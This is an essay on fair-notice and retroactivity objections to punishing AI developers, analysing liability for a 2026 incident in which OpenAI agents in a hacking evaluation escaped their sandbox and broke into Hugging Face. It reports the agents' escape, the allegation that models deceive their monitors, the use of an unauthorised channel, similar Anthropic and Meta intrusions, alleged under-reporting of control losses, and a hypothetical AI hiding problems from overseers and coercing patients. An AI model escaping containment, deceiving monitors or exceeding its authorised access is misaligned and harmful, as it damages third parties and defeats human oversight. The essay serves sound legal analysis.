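# Fair Notice and Retroactivity Objections to Punishing AI Developers After the Fact

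## What fair notice and the ban on retroactive punishment require

Fair notice and retroactivity objections are arguments against punishing people under a standard that did not exist, or that they could not have known, when they acted. Opponents raise them against proposals that would let a court or legislature punish the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for taking a risk that nobody had declared unacceptable when the developer built or released the system. The objections rest on the principle of *nulla poena sine lege* ("no punishment without law"), which allows punishment only under a law in force at the time of the act. Fair notice requires that people be able to find out beforehand what conduct is punishable and roughly how severely. A retroactive law attaches new legal consequences to acts that came before it.

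The principle is far older than modern constitutions. Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* (2021), an essay on a legal blog, traces it to the sixth-century Codex of Justinian, which applied new laws only to future cases unless the lawmaker expressly included pending ones. Thomas Aquinas held that a law has no force until the ruler has made it public. Thomas Hobbes called punishment under a law made after the deed "an act of hostility". William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought retroactive laws even more unreasonable than the emperor Caligula's practice of posting laws in small letters high on a pillar.

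### The parts of the principle

Lawyers use the Latin maxim for several related rules. Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks, treats the ban on retroactive crimes as the central rule and lists several corollaries. Legislatures must define crimes precisely. Judges may not extend a crime by analogy, which means applying it to an act that resembles the forbidden one but falls outside the text. If a criminal statute is ambiguous, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. In one Turkish case, a court reasoned by analogy to imprison a publisher under a provision that applied to editors-in-chief, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

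There is less agreement on who may make the law. According to Hasnas (2026), American criminal law courses begin by teaching that only the legislature may create crimes, partly because legislation appears to give more notice than judges' decisions do. Many countries require this, but *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (2019) points out that the United States Constitution does not, and that it allows state courts or executive agencies to define some crimes. So even if no statute covered an AI developer's conduct, another source of law may have.

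### Why punishment should wait for a law

One reason for these requirements is that people need to know the law in order to plan. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways: he decides every case ad hoc, keeps his rules secret, makes them retroactive, words them obscurely, lets them contradict each other, demands the impossible, changes them constantly, and ignores them when he judges. Fuller argued that a ruler who fails completely in any one of these ways has made no law at all, rather than bad law. Law guides people by giving them rules to follow, and nobody can follow a rule that hasn't been written yet. Fuller also thought that judging people by later rules disrespects their ability to direct their own lives.

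Fuller accepted some retroactive laws. He imagined a statute that makes marriages void unless the certificate carries an official stamp, and a breakdown at the state printing press that leaves couples without stamps. A later statute validating their marriages would repair the damage. *Judicial Review of Retroactive Rulemaking* opens with Fuller's remark that a retroactive statute often becomes indispensable "when things go wrong". Punishing developers retroactively after an AI disaster would also be a response to things going wrong, but it would hurt people who may have relied on the law, while the marriage statute helps people who did. Fuller also knew that the idea of repair can be used to excuse terrible acts, and he cited the 1934 German law that retroactively approved the murder of Ernst Röhm and hundreds of others.

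Another reason for the bans is to restrain officials, who could punish anyone if they were allowed to define the offence after choosing the offender. The criminal law textbook section *§ 5.01 Principle of Legality* gives the usual example of leaders who use the criminal law against their political enemies. This reason supports all three bans, because a vague crime, or one that judges may extend by analogy, leaves officials almost as free as a crime they invent afterwards. It applies even when the defendant knew the act was wrong.

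The third reason is desert. *Two Rules of Legality in Criminal Law*, a modern philosophical account, argues that the rules of legality come not from a single principle of legality but from two more basic principles of criminal justice. One is that nobody deserves punishment without a guilty mind, and the other is whatever principle lies behind the presumption of innocence. The first explains the bans on retroactive statutes and surprising judicial decisions, because people who break a rule that did not exist or was unclear have not shown the disregard for it that would make them blameworthy.

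Not everyone accepts these reasons. In *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking*, Kahan (1997) imagined a shopkeeper who forces an employee into sex by threatening to sack her and falsely accuse her of theft, in a state whose rape and extortion laws happen not to cover this conduct. Kahan saw nothing unfair in punishing the shopkeeper under a law made afterwards. He argued that people learn from their community, and hardly ever from statutes, that such things are wrong, and that a man who checks the statutes for a gap already knows he is doing wrong. *The Fair Notice Fiction* (2024) is also sceptical that statutes provide notice, arguing that only legal elites have ever been able to read them.

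Kahan made an exception for tax, securities and antitrust law, which regulate useful activities that society encourages within limits. People in these fields spend substantial sums to find out what the limits are, and Kahan wrote that punishing them retroactively is "just plain unfair". An ordinary AI model release by a company that tested its product and took legal advice looks like these regulated activities. A company that knew its model could kill people and hid the test results is much closer to the shopkeeper who made threats. The notice objection is therefore stronger for some developers than for others, even when the same statute is missing in each case.

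### The main legal texts

The United States Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing any "ex post facto law", a law made after the fact. The Supreme Court defined the phrase in 1798, in a dispute over an inheritance. A Connecticut probate court had rejected a will that favoured the Bull family, and the time for appeal had run out. The state legislature then cancelled the decision and ordered a new hearing, which the Bulls won. The Calders, who stood to inherit if the will failed, argued that the legislature had passed an ex post facto law.

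They lost. Justice Samuel Chase, in *Calder v. Bull*, listed what the Constitution forbids:

- laws that make an act criminal although it was innocent at the time
- laws that make a crime more serious than it was
- laws that increase the punishment
- laws that allow a conviction on less evidence, or different evidence, than before

Chase called other laws that reach into the past "retrospective." He considered them generally unjust, but said the clause did not prohibit them. He argued that the Constitution would hardly need a separate ban on states impairing contracts if "ex post facto" already covered private rights. He also cited acts of the British Parliament that declared conduct treason after the event or raised the penalty for it. Justice James Iredell added that factions are most tempted to abuse the criminal law, and that governments must sometimes disturb property to build roads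 and forts. Justice William Paterson admitted an "ardent desire" to extend the ban to all retrospective laws, but felt bound by the technical meaning of the words.

Historians have attacked this reading. Zoldan, in *The Civil Ex Post Facto Clause*, argues that the Court got the original meaning wrong. Mikhail (2019), in *James Wilson, Early American Land Companies, and the Original Meaning*, recounts an older accusation that the justices limited the clause to criminal law to help their colleague James Wilson, who was hiding from creditors and needed a retroactive bankruptcy law. The rule has nonetheless held for more than two centuries. *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains that outside criminal law, American legislatures may generally pass retroactive laws if they make their intention clear. Courts otherwise presume that the legislature did not intend a law to be retroactive,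 as the Supreme Court did in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*.

The ban on vague criminal laws comes from the Constitution's due process clauses, which forbid government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. *Vagueness as Impossibility* sets out the Supreme Court's two grounds for striking down a vague penal statute: ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, and police, prosecutors, judges and juries are left to do the legislature's job. Due process also restrains courts. Robinson (2005), in *Fair notice and fair adjudication*, counts among the doctrines of legality a bar on applying a judge's new reading of a criminal law to earlier acts. Chase's four categories do not provide that protection because they concern legislation.

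Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights governs retroactive punishment in Europe. It forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not an offence under national or international law at the time, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that then applied. States cannot suspend the article even in wartime. Its second paragraph still allows punishment for acts that were criminal under principles recognised by "civilised nations", wording that protects the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders.

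The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that "law" includes judges' decisions, and that people must be able to foresee their liability from the text, the courts' interpretation of it and, if need be, a lawyer's advice. Some vagueness at the edges is acceptable. People who carry on a profession must take special care in assessing its risks, so a French supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicinal products could not successfully claim that the conviction was unforeseeable. Courts may also develop an offence gradually if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and was reasonably foreseeable. Since someone must be the first person convicted under any statute, a lack of precedent does not by itself make a conviction unforeseeable. An AI company therefore could not win under Article 7 merely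 by showing that no court had applied an old offence to a model before.

### From compensation to criminal punishment

All of this concerns punishment, but courts can also make a company pay for other reasons. Compensatory damages cover a victim's loss. A civil penalty is money a company owes the state for breaking a regulation, and it requires no criminal conviction. A civil court can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter. Criminal punishment adds a conviction and, for individuals, possibly prison.

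The demand for prior law grows stricter along this scale because the reasons for it grow stronger. When a court considers compensation, the loss has already happened and somebody has to bear it. If the developer escapes liability because the rule surprised it, the victim bears the loss, despite having had no more warning than the developer. Punishment creates a further loss that nobody needs to suffer. It also expresses blame, which the developer must deserve. And compensation is limited to the proved loss, while officials or jurors can make a punishment as large as they choose unless the law sets a ceiling.

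Since *Calder*, American law on retroactivity has drawn its sharpest line between criminal and civil law. Punitive damages are hard to place on either side because civil courts award them to punish, which is a purpose of criminal law. In *Landgraf* the Supreme Court remarked that a statute imposing them retroactively would raise a serious constitutional question, and in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it required fair notice of how large they may be.

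The European Court of Human Rights pays less attention to labels. It considers whether the measure followed a conviction, its purpose, how national law classifies it, the procedure that produced it and its severity. A fine equal to the full value of an illegal building counted as a penalty even though an administrative body imposed it, and so did a fine for manipulating a stock market. Confiscation of a drug dealer's proceeds also counted, partly because the judge could adjust the sum to the dealer's guilt. A tax reassessment and the loss of a licence to act as a liquidator did not count. Because severity alone is not decisive, an order to pay a billion dollars to victims may not be a punishment, while a much smaller fine may require a law that was already in force when the conduct occurred.

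### Four complaints about one fine

Suppose a company called Larkmoor releases an AI model in year 1. In year 2 a customer uses the model to shut down a regional power grid for two days. In year 3 a criminal court heavily fines Larkmoor, and its lawyers argue that the fine is retroactive. Whether they are right depends on what the law was in year 1.

Perhaps no law covered the release in year 1, but the legislature passes a licensing act in year 3 and applies it to that release. The objection is then exactly the one that Chase described and Article 7 covers. Larkmoor could not have obeyed the act in year 1, however carefully the legislature worded it.

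Alternatively, a statute in force in year 1 may already have made it an offence to release a model without "reasonable care". This is an open standard, meaning that courts settle what it requires case by case. In year 3 a jury decides that reasonable care required another month of testing. Larkmoor's complaint is now that the rule was too vague, and vagueness is a matter of degree. The company knew it had a duty, and it could have asked lawyers, looked at what other developers did, or tested for longer to be safe. The European Court allows a jury to apply such a standard if the law defines the limits of the jury's discretion clearly enough.

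Larkmoor's objection is different if the law of year 1 plainly required a test for hacking ability, with a maximum fine of $1 million, and the company skipped the test. In year 3, a court orders it to pay $2 billion. Larkmoor cannot say that it thought its conduct was lawful, only that it could not have foreseen the size of the penalty. If the legislature raised the maximum between those years, both the American clause and Article 7 forbid applying the increase to Larkmoor. Courts can cause the same surprise. Spanish judges changed how they credited prison work against a thirty-year maximum term, so a prisoner who had expected to leave early lost the benefit, and the European Court found a violation.

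Finally, suppose the rule was clear and the penalty fixed. The statute forbids a release if the evidence available to the developer puts the yearly chance of a grid attack above 1 in 1,000. Larkmoor tested honestly and well, and estimated the chance at 1 in 5,000. The jurors of year 3 know about the two days without power, and they conclude that any competent developer would have seen a risk above the limit. The statute requires an ex ante judgment, based on what Larkmoor could know before the release, but the jurors made an ex post one, influenced by what they learned later. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

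Larkmoor has a real grievance in that last case, but nobody has made new law. Chase's list covers changes to the rules of evidence, not jurors who weigh the evidence badly under the old rules. A more exact standard would not have helped the company, which already had a numerical limit to meet. A dated record of its tests might have helped, or a fact-finder who did not know the outcome. Hindsight becomes retroactive lawmaking only if the court also changes the standard, for instance by deciding in year 3 that the limit had been 1 in 10,000 all along. If the year 1 statute had imposed strict liability, meaning liability for harm whether or not the developer was careful, the outcome would properly decide the case, and Larkmoor would have known that from the start.

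### Bentham's dog

When courts change a legal standard, they usually say they are only applying the existing one. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought this was how judges made all of the common law, the rules that English courts built up through their decisions. In his polemic *Truth versus Ashhurst* (reprinted in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 5*), he compared the method to training a dog: "you wait till he does it, and then beat him for it." Waldron (2016), in *Notes to The Rule of Law*, still lists "inherent retroactivity" among the well-known difficulties of the common law.

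The standard reply is that people, unlike the dog, already know most of what the court will tell them. Judges draw on principles that a community lives by, so a merchant who cheats a customer learns nothing new from the judgment. Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political philosopher, went further and identified the rule of law with the slow evolution of common law, as distinct from rule by legislation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*. Kahan agrees with Bentham that courts make law retroactively but rejects his complaint. Kahan thinks American courts are the right body to make criminal law this way, because they are at some distance from popular anger and deal with criminal law every day.

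The reply works better the more settled the practice is. Merchants have had centuries to agree on what counts as cheating, but AI developers have had only a few years to agree on how much testing a dangerous model needs, so a judge looking for a shared custom may find several competing ones. Any community would still recognise lying about a test result as wrong, and in cases like that Bentham's comparison fails for AI as it does for commerce.

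Beswick, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, defends retroactive precedent on another ground, that courts can resolve disputes over rights only in hindsight. This is persuasive when a victim sues for compensation, because the judge has to rule for one side or the other, and refusing to develop the law would leave the victim with the loss. It is much weaker when the court is considering punishment, because a judge who declines to punish Larkmoor under a new standard takes nothing from the people who lost their power and can still announce the standard for the next developer.

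## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm that no statute clearly covered

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether OpenAI broke any law that existed at the time, so the questions about Larkmoor also apply to a real company.

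### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and it had deliberately reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with little human direction, and their task was a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some agents went looking for the answers on other organisations' computers, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

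Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

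On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". According to its longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they linked the agents' activity to Hugging Face the next day. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit in November, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference would matter to a court judging OpenAI's care, because a company that catches its own agents looks more careful than one that hears about them from the victim.

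OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing partner, the test machines had internet access although Claude had been instructed that they did not. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. About a month later Anthropic described security changes it had made and its plans for an independent review. In August Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

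The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost little money. It was arguably a near miss, an event that did limited harm but could have ended in a far larger disaster. One legal proposal would have courts award punitive damages for near misses.

### The laws against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other provisions cover access with intent to defraud and knowingly sending code to cause damage. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a human who did what the agents did would probably have broken this law (*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026). But no human did it, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

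In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a way prosecutors could still succeed. A CFAA provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. OpenAI had set highly capable models to exploit software flaws, with safeguards switched off and some connection to outside networks, and the lawyers think this could qualify. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and running a risky test is not the same as intending to enter a stranger's computers.

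The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Morris and Porsche both meant their code to reach other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its models.

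A judge could still read the CFAA more broadly, perhaps by treating a model's aims as its developer's. There would be some evidence to use, because one agent wrote during the attack that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". But as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's shopping agents, but those agents were acting for human users. If a court convicted OpenAI on a reading that nobody had adopted before July 2026, the company would have a good case under the due process rule against applying surprising interpretations of a criminal law to earlier acts.

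The three lawyers also warn that developers may face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". They cite an executive order of 2 June 2026, in which President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order is not retroactive law, because it came before the break-in and, in any case, a president can change how eagerly prosecutors enforce the CFAA but not what it prohibits.

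British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya sees no sign of such intent here. Parliament passed the act long before software could find and exploit security flaws without a person directing it.

### Negligence

A victim who sues for compensation does not need to prove intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a question-and-answer article, reports that most civil claims over such intrusions would probably depend on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The claimant would have to show that the developer neglected precautions against foreseeable harm. The developer could answer that its precautions were reasonable, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do. A new California law, Assembly Bill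 316, bars the developer from arguing that the AI itself was to blame, but the developer may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

OpenAI had notice of this duty, since negligence law applied to it long before July. But no rule specified how much security a hacking test needs. OpenAI's own practice is part of the answer. Before the break-in, it used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that went wrong, and a claimant would ask why.

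OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate relies on hindsight, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from investigating the incident. To judge OpenAI fairly, a court would need to know what the monitor available in early July would have caught.

So far Hugging Face has not asked a court to decide the question. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue, although he feared attacks by agents whose makers are not accountable for them.

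### What counts as a "critical safety incident"

Three American states have passed laws specifically about the most advanced AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared that definition with the facts known in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

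Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused far less harm than any of these categories requires. The remaining category requires no injury, but an incident must meet several conditions at once.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so by getting around their restrictions and using stolen answers. But the agents might instead have used every available means without hiding anything, and deception is hard to define for software. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the attorney general's later allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive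 monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove this of these agents, it would help to meet the condition.

The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation, but had designed it to test hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the break-in arguably meets this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion.

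Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI has since weakened that argument by calling the incident a "warning shot" and accepting that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

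It made that statement too late to guide a decision about reporting. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so if OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August, three weeks before its full account appeared. Arnold and Llerena object that applying the definition requires information that only an investigation can produce, even though the purpose of a report is to start one.

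Even a clear answer would not settle whether OpenAI deserves punishment for the break-in, because these provisions require a developer to report an incident. A company that reported on time would have complied, however carelessly it had run the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after it made the connection.

### Is a new offence needed?

Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent for such an offence. Applying it to OpenAI's test of July 2026 would punish the company retroactively. Developers running future tests would have notice that careless containment is punishable, though they would still have to work out what counts as careless. The strict liability bills that some legislators prefer would hold developers liable regardless of how careful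 they were.

Arnold and Llerena also see a gap, but they ask for more information rather than punishment. They would extend reporting to unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and would let an agency update the list of reportable incidents by regulation. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was unfinished.

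Others think existing law already applies to OpenAI. They include Cohen and colleagues, California's attorney general, and LASST, a public interest law group that sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

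The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different laws. The gap is in the criminal statutes, which require intent. Not every claim under negligence, consumer protection or nuisance law does, so a careless developer can be held liable under existing rules.

### Do a developer's own warnings give it notice?

California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and part of the evidence is that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Hugging Face also said the intrusion matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. On this view, developers who predicted the harm can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

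But fair notice means notice of what the law punishes, which a warning of danger does not give. Boxers know that boxing can kill, but that does not tell them that the law will punish them for a fair fight. A developer's predictions of harm therefore cannot make up for the lack of an offence. They matter where a law already bases liability on what the developer knew or should have known, as in negligence and recklessness, because they help to prove that the company fell short of that standard.

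Warnings prove more when they are specific. A general forecast that AI will be used in cyberattacks gives a company little reason to expect its own models to leave a particular test environment. Arnold and Llerena find it "hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape". By the summer of 2026, however, there were closer parallels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. And in April, KQED reported, an early Mythos model from Anthropic had escaped from a sealed-off system at a researcher's request, then done more than the researcher asked.

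The best evidence of notice comes from inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in the company's research systems. Staff made repairs and restarted the hacking tests, but the leaders who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have led to a faster response.

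Hindsight could make those signals look clearer than they were, so a court would need to be careful in judging how much they should have worried OpenAI's staff. But it would not need hindsight to establish what the staff had seen, because the team made its observation about six weeks before the break-in. This may be why a coalition of Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of earlier intrusions as well as those of the Hugging Face attack, as reported in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

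Using public warnings as evidence gives developers a reason to stop publishing them. Arnold and Llerena similarly worry that companies which voluntarily share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Courts could reduce the problem by giving more weight to a company's own test results than to its general remarks about the future.

Mishcon de Reya adds that the next company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to plead ignorance. This is surely right for negligence, since any developer that runs a hacking test now does so after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all described how theirs went wrong. The point is weak against Anthropic, whose first intrusion dates from April. It also does little to help a prosecutor under the Computer Misuse Act. A company that knows its models might break into someone's computers still does not intend them to, so the intent requirement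 would protect that company much as it protects OpenAI.

### The lawsuits

News coverage up to early December 2026 describes civil suits over the break-in and official inquiries into it, including one by members of a Senate subcommittee, but no criminal charge, fine or settlement. The state suits rely on general law. Florida's began on 1 June, before the break-in, when Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the dangers of ChatGPT, especially to children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court.

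On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues, and cited the Hugging Face break-in among other incidents. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that he wanted the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes his explanation: "we ask the court to do what OpenAI will not do for itself". OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

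An injunction mostly avoids the retroactivity objection because it governs the company's future conduct, and the court can punish only later disobedience. But a judge would be writing safety rules for a single developer under a trade practices statute that gives no guidance on testing AI. Florida also seeks civil penalties, which do concern past conduct. OpenAI could argue that a ban on "unfair" practices gave it no notice of how it had to contain a model, but it could not claim a similar lack of notice about the ban on deception.

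California combined the two kinds of claim when it sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a whole community shares) and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control. The state says OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. A company spokesperson objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it makes it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

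Bonta wants a court to order an end to the alleged practices and the surrender of any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both of the named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Before it ran its tests, OpenAI could have looked up the penalty for each violation, but it could not have looked up how many violations a court would find.

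## Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay for disasters that did not happen

A court that awards compensation starts from the harm the victim suffered. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in and won, it could recover the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, a small sum for either company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts should also award punitive damages for the catastrophe a developer risked when its AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

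Weil set out the plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as negligence. The plan also includes strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's capabilities. He presented the same plan in February 2026, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026), and in October he again called for changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and American insurance markets, also recommends expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks.

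### Why compensation cannot deter the largest harms

Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance. If its model kills 10,000 people and a court values each life at $10 million, the developer owes $100 billion and goes bankrupt. If the model kills a million people, the developer owes $10 trillion but can still pay only $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to keep the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one. After human extinction, no plaintiff or court would remain to make the developer pay anything.

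Weil would base punitive damages on the risk of harms too large to insure, which he calls uninsurable risk. His paper used a threshold of $1 trillion for such harms, but in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he put the largest current insurance policies at about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by showing that they can buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

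Weil illustrates how far a company's interests can differ from everyone else's by imagining a model with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million per life, the risk to eight billion people costs the world $80 billion on average, more than the average gain of $50 billion. But a company with only $50 billion to lose would value the same risk at $50,000, so it would release the model.

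### The drug trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it hides the shortage from the people overseeing the trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue.

Weil considers this a near miss because the system pursued its task in a way its developer never wanted, and happened to do so on a small scale. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, but Weil argues that the developer could not have been confident before release that any failure would be this limited.

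In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil gives figures for the example. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in total compensation. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm gives an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

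That result is strange if the purpose of a lawsuit is to repair what the defendant did to the plaintiff, which lawyers call corrective justice. The participants did not suffer the catastrophe and have no special claim to be paid for it. The *Yale Law Journal* note *Reconciling Punitive Damages with Tort Law's Normative Framework* discusses the tension between corrective justice and punitive damages. Weil's aim is deterrence, which depends on what the developer pays, not on who receives it. He suggests diverting part of the money to an AI safety fund.

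### The formula

More than one group of victims may sue over the same system, so the courts need a way to divide the punitive damages among them. Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to compensate.
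- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the harms that the developer could compensate.

EP and EA are based on an elasticity, which is the percentage reduction in the risk of catastrophe divided by the percentage reduction in the plaintiff's expected injury from the same precautions. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. Teaching the system not to deceive people would have protected the drug trial's participants and might also prevent much worse behaviour, so their case would have a high elasticity. If a patient received the wrong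 dose because of a simple data-entry fault, the elasticity would be low and the patient would receive little or nothing in punitive damages.

Suppose N is $2 billion, the participants' injuries make up half of the compensable harm, and their elasticity is half the average. Their punitive award would be $500 million. The elasticities are meant to stop developers from fixing only the small faults that lead to lawsuits. A developer that reduces minor injuries but not the risk of catastrophe can expect to pay less compensation but the same punitive damages, unless it eliminates the minor injuries altogether.

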